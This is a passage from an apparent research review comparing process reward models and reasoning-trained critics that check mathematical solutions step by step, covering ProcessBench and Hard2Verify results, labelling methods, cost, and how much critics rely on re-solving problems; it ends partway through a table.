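The cosine problem from ProcessBench, whose answer is 152, shows how the two can differ. Step 2 of the solution uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). Suppose a completer writes eight endings from there. Six simplify this to cos 28° and answer 28. A seventh applies the false identity again, this time to 28°, and gets 180° − 28° = 152°, because the two sign errors cancel. The eighth goes back to cos 208° and uses the correct identity, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which also gives 152. The soft label is 2/8, or 0.25. The hard label is 1, so the scorer is trained to treat the false identity as a correct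 step.

The opposite mistake happens on difficult problems, where a correct step gets a hard label of 0 if all eight of the completer's attempts fail.

Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 steps from solutions to grade-school maths problems by hand. With four endings per step, the hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time. More endings made the hard labels less accurate, because each extra ending gives a wrong step another chance to reach the right answer. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of endings grew, but scorers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

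*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a version of the method to reasoning about software tests. People checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, or about 10%.

### From school problems to olympiad problems

The table gives balanced F1 on ProcessBench, with the reasoning-trained o1-mini for comparison. The first three scorers come from the original tests by Zheng and colleagues, and the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models come from later work by Zhang and colleagues.

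| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| 7B scorer trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

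Skywork-PRM-7B scored slightly higher than the scorer trained on human labels on grade-school problems, but less than half as high on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench it located 17.9% of the errors and accepted 31.9% of the correct solutions. Both rates are low, so a different threshold could not have fixed its low score.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for this decline, both about automatic labels. One is that the labels depend heavily on the model that generated the solutions, so a scorer trained on them may not transfer to steps written by other models. The other is that a right answer is weaker evidence of right steps when the problem is hard. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH.

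Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the labels more directly by training the same 7-billion-parameter network, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on four sets.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | OlympiadBench errors located | OlympiadBench sound solutions passed | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 7.4% | 93.8% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 40.1 |
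| Chat model as judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 56.5 |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. With labels from a chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the scorer located about twice as many olympiad errors and no longer rejected most of the error-free solutions. The earlier rejections would be expected if many correct steps had been labelled 0 because no ending solved the problem. Such mislabelling cannot explain the first row, where the scorer passed almost everything. Math-Shepherd's problems are easier, so its completer may often have reached the right answer despite wrong steps.

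The human-labeled set, PRM800K, gave the best result with the fewest solutions. It covers one model's solutions to one collection of problems, yet the scorer trained on it generalized to olympiad problems and to solutions by Qwen and Llama models. This is some evidence that the first of Zheng and colleagues' explanations is incomplete. Label quality seems to have mattered more than the variety of solutions, although PRM800K differs from the other sets in both respects.

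Researchers had missed much of this because they usually tested scorers by best-of-N selection, in which the scorer picks one of N solutions and only its final answer is graded. This test reversed the ranking. Picking from eight solutions, the scorer trained on the team's own continuation labels averaged 65.9% correct answers over seven test sets, and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. A majority vote without a scorer got 66.2%.

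Best-of-N selection favours a scorer that can predict whether the final answer is correct, even if it cannot judge the steps. Zhang and colleagues found signs that some step scorers had come to work this way. In four open scorers, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, more than 40% of solutions received their lowest score on the last step, which usually contains the answer.

Researchers are still trying to improve automatic labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) replaces continuation counts with a measure meant to favour steps that move a model towards the correct answer. This raised the average on ProcessBench from 27.7 to 34.6, still well below the 2024 result with human labels.

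### Scorers that overtook an early reasoning critic

Zhang and colleagues combined two imperfect labelling methods to train their own scorers. They labelled solutions by continuation, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the same steps, and kept a solution only if both methods found the first error at the same step. In a trial, about 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A scorer trained on those solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all 860,000 with the judge's labels.

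The resulting Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Both beat QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 71.5 with eight votes per solution. The larger scorer's main advantage over QwQ on OlympiadBench was that it accepted 82.0% of the correct solutions, while QwQ accepted 54.6%. It also located somewhat more of the errors (67.9% against 61.4%). On average, o1-mini still scored almost ten points higher than the larger Qwen model.

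Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 when prompted as a critic and 73.5 after being retrained as a scorer. The much larger chat model that had checked its training labels scored 61.2 as a critic. The two labelling methods probably make different mistakes, so requiring them to agree removes many of each method's mistakes.

The new scorers also did better on solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B located the error in 14.7% of them, the scorer trained on PRM800K in 28.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 64.5%.

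Judged by ProcessBench alone, the 72-billion-parameter scorer, released in January 2025, is still close to recent commercial models. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models on the benchmark in *LeanPRM*. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 84.9, and GPT-5.6 Sol lowest, at 79.8. The older scorer is within seven points of Claude Sonnet 5 and two points of GPT-5.6 Sol, though small gaps are hard to interpret because the prompts differed.

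In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the old human labels in PRM800K to reason before labelling steps. It scored 83.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the larger one-pass scorer trained on the same source. Qwen3-4B had already scored 74.3 before this training, so the training accounts for only 8.7 points of the 26.5-point gap.

### The fall on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues included six open step scorers in their tests on Hard2Verify, whose solutions are mostly proofs by frontier models. The table compares three of these scorers with three reasoning-trained critics whose ProcessBench scores were similar to the best scorer's. The critics' ProcessBench scores come from Sun and colleagues, who tested them with thinking on.

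| Model | ProcessBench, balanced F1 | Hard2Verify, first errors located | Hard2Verify, sound solutions passed | Hard2Verify, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (scorer) | 78.3 | 28.0% | 55.6% | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (scorer) | 73.5 | 25.6% | 44.4% | 32.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (scorer) | 42.1 | 5.5% | 17.6% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 75.7 | 22.8% | 69.0% | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-14B (reasoning) | 76.0 | 24.1% | 83.3% | 37.3 |
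| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 76.5 | 15.8% | 88.1% | 26.8 |

The best scorer dropped 41 points between the two benchmarks, and the three Qwen3 critics, which reason at length, dropped between 39 and 50. So the scorer's drop alone is not evidence that judging a step in one pass is especially unreliable on hard material. The 72-billion-parameter scorer did as well on Hard2Verify as Qwen3-14B, and better than the chat models GPT-4.1 (21.3) and Kimi K2 (31.4).

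Stronger reasoning-trained critics scored much higher, at 57.3 for o3 and 69.7 for GPT-5. None of the six scorers was built on a comparably strong model, so the gap between GPT-5 and the best scorer reflects both the strength of the underlying model and the value of writing out the reasoning. The results don't show how much each contributed.

Hard2Verify differs from ProcessBench in at least four ways: its problems are harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, most of the solutions are proofs or other open-ended answers, and the labelling rule is stricter. Comparing the subsets of ProcessBench, which share one labelling rule, gives a rough idea of how much difficulty alone matters. The best scorer did 16 points worse on Omni-MATH than on grade-school problems. It did another 34 points worse on Hard2Verify, and that drop must come from the other three changes and any further increase in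 difficulty.

The scorer's training gives reasons to expect it to struggle with both solutions from unfamiliar models and proofs. It was trained on solutions from Alibaba's Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math series. Two Qwen2.5-Math models also wrote 768 of the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, so almost a quarter of that test was in a familiar style. Hard2Verify contains none of their solutions. Continuation labels also require a final answer to compare with a key, which a proof does not have, so the method could not have labelled proofs for training.

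*LeanPRM* provides some evidence on how the standard of rigour in training labels affects a critic. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared two copies of Qwen3-4B, one trained on PRM800K and the other on proofs labelled by Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean's labels can count a true step as wrong if its justification is inadequate, which is stricter than ProcessBench's rule. The copy trained on PRM800K did better on ProcessBench, scoring 83.0 to the other's 74.9. The Lean-trained copy did better on Hard2Verify, by 72.8 to 63.1, measured by the average of error recall and acceptance rate for whole solutions. They caution that they cannot tell how much of the benefit of Lean training came from the labels and how much from practice on proofs.

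On Hard2Verify, the best scorer rejected 78% of the flawed solutions but identified the right step in only 28%. It also rejected 44% of the sound ones, so a rejection was weak evidence that a solution was flawed. GPT-5's labels for every step led to the rejection of 94% of the flawed solutions and 14% of the sound ones.

The acceptance rates for the scorers are rough. The critics judged all 200 solutions, but the published percentages for the two Qwen2.5-Math scorers are consistent with a set of only 100, of which 18 were sound, so accepting one more sound solution would raise the rate by almost six points. Pandit and colleagues used 100 solutions from the benchmark to choose each scorer's threshold, an advantage the critics did not have. A poorly chosen threshold is therefore unlikely to explain much of the fall, although they chose it for combined performance on three tasks, not the first-error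 task alone.

Chance level in the first-error task is about 10, not the 50 that Pandit and colleagues used when they described the scorers as significantly worse than random guessing. The best scorer's 37.3 is nearly four times chance level, while the two Skywork scorers, at 8.4 and 7.5, were at about chance level.

### Cost, continuous scores and reliable output

A step scorer processes a solution in one pass without generating text, so the compute it needs depends only on the length of the text and the size of the network. A reasoning critic may generate thousands of tokens per check, and the number is hard to predict.

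Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, timed the two approaches on problems from the AIME 2025 competition, using a single H100 graphics processor. Their 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, which gives one score to a whole solution, checked 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds. Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that reasons before its verdict, took 3,424 seconds to check each solution twice. Writing the 32 solutions had taken 1,434 seconds.

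The ratio of about 2,000 to 1 overstates how much time reasoning adds, because Heimdall is 21 times as large as the scorer and checked everything twice. Multiplying the scorer's time by 21, a crude correction for size, gives about 35 seconds, compared with about 1,700 seconds for one round of Heimdall, which is a ratio of about 50. The same adjustment to the amount of arithmetic leaves a ratio of 3 or 4. Most of the remaining delay is because a model writes tokens one at a time but can read a whole solution in parallel.

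A faster check can be the better choice even if it is less accurate. Montgomery and colleagues generated 32 solutions per problem with a reasoning-trained model. Choosing the solution with the highest score gave 60.8% correct answers, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote. Weighting the vote by adding up the scores behind each answer gave 68.8%. With the same total time, combinations of scoring and voting beat Heimdall up to about 22 minutes per problem, because faster checking left time to generate more solutions. Heimdall did better with more time. These tests measure only whether final answers are correct, so they do not show that a fast scorer can find a faulty step.

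Weighted voting works because a scorer returns a number between 0 and 1, not just a verdict. Search methods also use these scores on incomplete solutions. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, a scorer rates every partial line of reasoning after each step, and the search continues only from the three with the highest scores. A reasoning critic can produce a graded score too, for example the share of several runs that accept a solution, but each run adds computation.

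What a step score means depends on the labels used to train the scorer. Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying the step scores, or taking the lowest, worked best for scorers trained on human or judge labels. For scorers trained on continuations, using only the last step's score worked better, because each score already predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Turning scores into verdicts also requires a threshold, and Pandit and colleagues report that results can vary considerably with the threshold chosen.

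A scorer's output always has the right form, but a critic that writes text can fail to give a usable verdict. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two verifiers to reason about proofs. On Hard2Verify, their software could not read the 8-billion-parameter model's answers for 9% of the solutions and the 4-billion-parameter model's answers for 2%. On the answers it could read, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 74.7 and 75.1, so unreadable output accounted for much of the larger model's lower overall score.

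## How much of the gain comes from solving the problem again

A critic that solves a problem correctly can reject any solution with a different answer without checking its steps. Reasoning-trained models solve far more problems than chat models do, so part of their lead as critics could come from this shortcut. How large a part matters in practice, because a critic that relies on its own answer is weakest on problems it cannot solve, where people most want a second opinion.

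### Four ways to check a solution

In their written reasoning, critics mainly recompute a step, try a counterexample, substitute the final answer back into the problem, or solve the problem again from the beginning. Researchers sometimes ask for these checks explicitly. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) asked a small reasoning model to run at least two checks before changing its own answer, and suggested substituting the answer back in, testing units and bounds, and solving the problem independently.

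The cosine problem from ProcessBench shows what each move can establish. It asks for the n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution under review uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) in step 2 and gets 28.

- Recomputing step 1 gives 568 − 360 = 208, so that step is right.
- Trying θ = 30° as a counterexample, as QwQ-32B-Preview did, shows that the identity is false, so the error is in step 2.
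- Substituting the answer back shows that 28 is wrong, since cos 28° is positive and cos 568° is negative, but the error could be in any step.
- Re-solving gives n = 152. This differs from 28, so again there is an error somewhere.

Only the counterexample leads directly to the label that the first-error task requires. A critic that has solved the problem again must still compare its working with the solution's. This comparison is easy here if both include cos 208°, and harder if the critic used another method, such as drawing the angles on a circle.

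Searching for a counterexample can also fail. At θ = 90°, both sides of the false identity are zero, so a critic that tried only that angle would miss the error. Checking a final answer by substitution takes little computation, but it doesn't work for a proof, which has no final answer to substitute.

Some researchers try to restrict critics to local checking. A baseline prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) asks for checks of algebra, edge cases and the conditions of theorems, and forbids a fresh full solution. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the instruction "Do NOT solve the problem" for a set of simple reasoning tasks. The usual ProcessBench prompt has no such rule. Even with the rule, a model with thousands of words of private reasoning can still solve the problem.

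### Splitting error recall in two

Suppose a critic can solve the problem behind a share s of the flawed solutions. Let d₁ be its error recall on those solutions and d₀ its error recall on the rest. Then

error recall = s·d₁ + (1 − s)·d₀.

An invented example shows how the formula could divide a gain. A chat critic with s = 0.4, d₁ = 0.6 and d₀ = 0.2 has an error recall of 0.24 + 0.12, or 36%. A reasoning-trained critic with s = 0.8, d₁ = 0.85 and d₀ = 0.35 has a recall of 0.68 + 0.07, or 75%. If the chat critic solved as many problems as the reasoning-trained critic but kept its own d₁ and d₀, its recall would be 0.48 + 0.04, or 52%. So 16 points of the 39-point gain would be associated with solving more problems, and 23 with finding more errors at a given solve rate.

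To calculate this for real critics, researchers would have to test whether each critic can solve the problem behind each flawed solution, then compute its error recall separately for the problems it can solve and those it cannot. They would need several attempts per problem, because a model may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next.

Even then, the 16 points would not measure how much of the gain comes from re-solving. The problems a critic can solve tend to be easier, and errors in solutions to them may be easier to spot just by reading. Re-solving could also account for some of the other 23 points if the reasoning-trained critic does it more often.

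Isolating the effect of re-solving requires an experiment that prevents the critic from doing it. If recall on the solvable problems then falls from d₁ to d₁′, re-solving them accounts for s·(d₁ − d₁′) of overall recall. Failed attempts may add a little more, because the critic's wrong answer usually differs from the wrong answer it is checking, which leads it to reject a flawed solution for a bad reason. In the first-error task, the critic would still have to name the right step.

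Yeadon and colleagues included conditions of this kind in their 2026 study of physics solutions. In one, the critic receives the known correct answer and looks again for the first wrong step. In a control condition, it looks again without the answer, so the difference between the two is the effect of the answer. In another condition, the critic sees the solution one step at a time, without the reference answer, and decides whether the current step introduces the first error. It can still solve the problem privately, but it can't compare its final answer with the solution's until the last step.

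### A minimum from right answers with wrong steps

The published ProcessBench results allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from solving the problem again. Some flawed solutions reach the right final answer, so a critic that only compares final answers has no basis for rejecting them.

Zheng and colleagues drew 500 solutions with wrong answers and 500 with right answers from each of the harder collections. The table combines these counts with o1-mini's error recall, which was 80.2% on OlympiadBench and 74.8% on Omni-MATH.

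| | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 661 | 759 |
| Flawed, with a wrong final answer | 500 | 500 |
| Flawed, with a right final answer | 161 | 259 |
| Errors that o1-mini located | about 530 | about 568 |
| Minimum that comparing answers cannot explain | about 30 | about 68 |

On Omni-MATH, comparing answers can flag at most 500 of the 759 flawed solutions. o1-mini located about 568 errors, so it must have found at least 68 of them, or 12%, by some other method.

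This minimum relies on very generous assumptions about re-solving, namely that o1-mini solved all 500 problems where the given solution had a wrong answer, noticed every mismatch and named the right step each time. If o1-mini instead did equally well on flawed solutions whether their answers were right or wrong, about 194 of its 568 successes (34%) would be on solutions with right answers.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the 68. A critic that could not tell flawed solutions with right answers from sound ones would reject both at the same rate. o1-mini rejected 8.3% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions. At that rate it would have rejected about 21 of the 259 flawed ones and named the right step in only some of those. The same calculation for OlympiadBench gives about 7 rejections, compared with a minimum of 30.

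Label noise is harder to rule out. Experts often disagreed about the first error in Omni-MATH solutions, and Zheng and colleagues used a chat model to judge whether final answers were right. They removed the solutions, under 1%, that had a wrong answer but in which the experts found no error. The chat model's mistakes alone could account for the 68 only if about a quarter of the 259 solutions actually had wrong answers.

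A more basic limitation is that the calculation covers only comparisons of final answers. A critic that solves the whole problem again can also compare intermediate results, which could expose a wrong step in a solution with the right answer.

The calculation also concerns o1-mini's total, not its lead over chat models. GPT-4o located about 343 errors on Omni-MATH, fewer than 500, so comparing answers could in principle account for all or none of them.

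Hard2Verify gives a stronger result that does apply to the lead. Of its 200 solutions, 157 answer open-ended questions, which leaves 43 with a final answer that a critic could compare with its own. GPT-5 located 99 first errors, so at least 56 of them were in open-ended solutions. The chat model GPT-4.1 located 19. Even if all 19 were in open-ended solutions, GPT-5 located at least 37 more there, out of a total lead of 80. At least 46% of GPT-5's lead therefore cannot come from comparing final answers.

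For o3, the same reasoning gives at least 12 of 55 additional errors, or 22%. A critic could still write its own proof and compare the two arguments, but proofs of the same result often differ, so a mismatch would be much weaker evidence of an error.

### What happens when the critic gets the problem wrong

Critics do re-solve problems, most visibly when they get them wrong. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open chat models as both solvers and critics on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning. The critics judged whole solutions, and a solution counted as right or wrong based only on its final answer, so the results do not measure whether a critic can find a wrong step.

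In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right. GPT-4o, as critic, agreed that there were six possible outcomes and that two were favourable. It then calculated the probability itself, got 1/5, and rejected the solution because of that wrong answer, even though the individual steps had passed its checks.

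To measure how often this happened, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check whether each of GPT-4o's critiques contained its own full or partial solution, and then whether that solution contained a mistake. They used 5,000 correct solutions from each of four difficulty levels. Mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions became more common as problems got harder, and on hard problems they appeared in 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected a correct solution.

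That is good evidence that faulty re-solving accompanies many false alarms, but the detector's definition of solving is so broad that recomputing one line could qualify. It includes partial and implicit solutions, and any statement about what is actually true in the problem. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the share only for false alarms. Without the same figure for correct verdicts, it is impossible to say how many of the false alarms the mistakes caused.

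Results on multiple-choice questions are a more distinctive sign that critics solve the problem again. On the hardest questions written in ordinary language, the critics' balanced accuracy, the average of error recall and acceptance rate, fell below the 50% that random verdicts would give. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to critics solving the question and matching answers, and simple arithmetic shows why that would push balanced accuracy below 50%.

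Suppose a question has three options, and the critic always picks a wrong one and rejects any solution with a different answer. It rejects every correct solution, but it also accepts half of the wrong solutions because they give the same wrong answer it chose. It therefore accepts 0% of correct solutions and has an error recall of 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options, a wrong solution would match the critic's choice only one time in nine, and balanced accuracy would be 44%, much closer to chance. A critic that judged only the steps would have no obvious reason to do worse than chance.

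### Solving ability and error recall

If critics were accurate mainly because they re-solve the problem, better solvers should be better critics. Zhou and colleagues found a strong correlation across all the problems between a model's solving ability and its balanced accuracy as a critic. The relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9.

The link between solving problems and judging solutions weakened at both ends of the difficulty scale. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points. Since both models could solve those problems, the difference must come from how they used what they knew or how well they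 read the solution.

Balanced accuracy combines the rate of accepting correct solutions with error recall. As problems got easier, the chat models accepted more of the correct solutions, but their error recall showed no clear trend. Easier problems mean a larger s in the formula, so recall should have risen if knowing the answer helped these critics catch errors. However, failed attempts to re-solve the problem could hide this effect. A critic that reaches a wrong answer rejects most solutions, including the flawed ones, so its recall on hard problems may be high even if it hasn't found the errors.

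Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on. For these two critics, error recall did rise as problems got easier, in all three subject areas. The formula predicts this trend if d₁ is larger than d₀, so the critics may be finding errors partly by knowing the answer. But the same trend would also appear if their local checks worked better on easier material.

A prompt that requires the critic to solve the problem first could have provided a more direct test. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B such a prompt, telling it to use its own solution as the reference, but they did so to check whether the main trends depended on the prompt's wording. The trends held, with the critic still accepting correct solutions more often on easier problems. The comparison does not establish whether solving first improved the critic's verdicts.

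### Models that can solve a problem and still misjudge it

Models sometimes fail to use their ability to solve a question when they judge answers to it. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question and, separately, to solve it. Among questions that a model solved correctly, it chose the worse answer in 14.9% to 35.2% of cases, depending on the model.

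In one case, a small Qwen model correctly found that the point (8, 2) lies on a graph and that its coordinates add up to 10. When judging solutions to the same question, it praised the steps of one that gave 4 and criticised the one that gave 10.

When Sun, Yu and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, most of the failures disappeared and all the judges reached about 95%. They traced the problem to models solving less well while judging, so a model may solve a question in a test but fail to solve it while reviewing someone else's answer. A value of s from a separate solving test will then be too high.

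Their results include one comparison that bears on reasoning training. The table gives the share of solved questions that each of two models misjudged.

| Source of questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 33.7% | 15.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 33.7% | 28.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 44.5% | 47.2% |

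A judge that guesses is right half the time, so these figures understate how often the judges failed to use their own solutions. Assuming a judge either used its solution correctly or guessed, the chat model used its solution on about 33% of the mathematics questions it could solve, and the reasoning model on about 69%. On graduate-level science questions, both models' accuracy was close to chance.

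In mathematics, then, the reasoning model was much more reliable at turning its solving ability into correct verdicts. The difference is in d₁, not s, but the judge only had to choose between two answers and never had to locate an error. The models also differ in their base training, because DeepSeek built the distilled one on a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics.

### Giving the judge an answer

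Another way to study re-solving is to change which answer the judge has available. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) did this in *No Free Labels* with five chat models as judges. Human experts wrote or corrected reference answers to 200 questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Six models answered every question, and three people with degrees in finance graded each of the 1,200 responses. After removing the 13% of cases without a clear verdict, they compared the five judges' grades with the human ones.

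They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

When GPT-4o graded single responses without a reference, kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.21 on questions it could not. With a human-written reference, kappa rose to 0.59 and 0.67, so the reference helped much more on the questions GPT-4o could not answer.

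The judges also compared pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, with no reference, their own answer as the reference, or a human-written reference. The second condition comes close to forcing a judge to re-solve the problem before its verdict. Each cell below gives kappa for the three conditions in that order.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered incorrectly |
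|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.28 / 0.14 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 / 0.74 / 0.91 | 0.27 / 0.19 / 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.22 / 0.13 / 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 / 0.45 / 0.65 | 0.10 / 0.08 / 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.12 / 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.16 / 0.09 / 0.52 |

Using a judge's own answer as the reference raised its agreement with the human graders when that answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. Most of the gains were large. Each loss was smaller than its margin of error, but all five judges showed one. When the judges graded single responses, using their own answers had mixed effects, so the pattern depends on the task.

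The results suggest that chat models judging without a reference were not making full use of answers they could have worked out, since supplying those answers helped so much. They also suggest that re-solving is risky, because it improves judgment only on problems the judge can already solve.

The correctness of a reference mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.61 with its answers as references and 0.69 with human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one, and 0.50 with an answer to a different question.

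None of these judges was a reasoning-trained model, and none had to find a wrong step. Knowing the right answer may be almost all a judge needs to grade a short finance question, but it helps very little with an olympiad solution that reaches the right answer by a bad step.

### When the judge prefers its own belief

A supplied answer helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told the judges to grade responses against the reference, so a response that matched the wrong answer should pass. Judges don't need to know the subject for this task, and knowing it may get in the way.

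When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answer with a random one of the same type, such as another person's name, Qwen3-30B's accuracy as a judge on one set of questions fell from 98.5% to 69.7%. The model's reasoning version fell only from 98.7% to 91.5%, and GPT-5 from 98.4% to 95.7%. On school science questions, where the models were probably more confident in their own answers, accuracy fell by 49.3, 13.8 and 2.3 points respectively. The judges' most common mistake was to reject a response that matched the false reference.

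The drop almost disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own answer to the question. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, but tended not to when the reference contradicted their own answers. Prompting chat models to reason step by step did not fix this.

These results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges were easily misled by wrong references. The difference may come from how confident a judge is in its own answer. Many of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions were difficult, and the wrong references were edited versions of good ones. Lee and colleagues asked about well-known facts and often replaced the correct reference with an absurd answer. When they used plausible wrong answers instead, Qwen3-30B lost only 5.8 points on the first set of questions, compared with 28.9 when the wrong answers were random.

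Reasoning-trained judges were much less likely to let their own beliefs override the reference. This suggests that long reasoning helps a model keep to the task when it is asked to compare a response with something in the prompt. It does not mean that these judges re-solve problems less when they have no reference.

### Solving the problem and forgetting to judge

Sometimes a critic solves the problem and never gives a verdict on the solution. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed this in reasoning models with no special training as critics. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview and several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. A substantial number of outputs contained no usable verdict. In some of these, the model had tried to solve the problem from scratch, and its final output was not in the required form.

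Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from the models' training. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning rewarded such models for producing a final answer to a mathematics problem, and a critic's prompt also begins with one. Khalifa and colleagues do not count these cases separately from other unusable outputs, such as endless repetition, so their results do not show how common the habit was. Fine-tuning on a small set of good critiques made unusable verdicts much rarer in most of the models.

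A missing verdict counts as wrong, so it lowers a critic's scores even if the critic solved the problem correctly. Suppose a critic would otherwise have an error recall of 70% and an acceptance rate of 90%. If it fails to give a verdict on a random 10% of solutions, the rates fall to 63% and 81%, and balanced F1 drops from 78.8 to 70.9.

### Whether solving and checking are separate skills

All of these attempts to measure re-solving depend on a distinction between it and local checking that can reasonably be questioned, because recomputing a step means solving a small problem. Testing cos θ = cos(180° − θ) takes much the same knowledge of cosines as finding that n = 152. If training improves that shared knowledge, a model will get better at both solving and checking, even if it never compares its own answer with the solution's. The strong correlation that Zhou and colleagues found between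 the two abilities would then be no evidence of how critics reach their verdicts.

The objection is right that solving and critiquing abilities are correlated, and it also explains why a detector has trouble telling a partial solution from a careful check. But a model can be good at solving problems and still be poor at judging solutions. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct was a worse critic than the general model of the same size, although it specialises in mathematics. The judges in *S2J* misjudged answers to many questions that they could solve.

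In a training experiment by Sun, Yu and colleagues, practice at solving problems improved a model's judging only when combined with practice at judging. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve a question and then judge two answers to it. Rewarding only the solution lowered the model's accuracy in judging factual and mathematical correctness from 56.7% to 53.4%. Rewarding only the verdict instead raised it to 62.5%, and rewarding both raised it to 65.5%.

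Solving and checking therefore seem to be different skills that draw on common knowledge. Researchers can separate the kinds of evidence behind a verdict more cleanly than they can separate the two skills. If a critic still finds the wrong step when the solution's final answer is hidden, or when the critic's own answer is wrong, then it did not need to compare answers to reach that verdict. Evidence that a critic can solve the problem, or even that it did, does not show that its verdict depended on the answer it got.

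## How accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning allowed

A critic can reason more about the same solution in one longer run, in several runs whose verdicts are combined, or in a separate run for each step. A longer run adds waiting time because the model writes its tokens one after another. Separate runs can happen in parallel, so eight runs use about eight times as much compute as one but need not take longer.

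A longer run may find an error that the critic would always miss in a short run, while repeating a run helps only if the critic finds the error some of the time.

### Longer runs

OpenAI's GPT-5 and its open gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings, which change how much a model tends to write but don't set a fixed number of tokens. Pandit and colleagues compared the settings on Hard2Verify, with the critics labelling every step. The table gives balanced F1 scores. GPT-5's low-effort score is calculated from its reported relative gain of 12.3%.

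| Critic | Low effort | High effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 70.9 | 11.2 |
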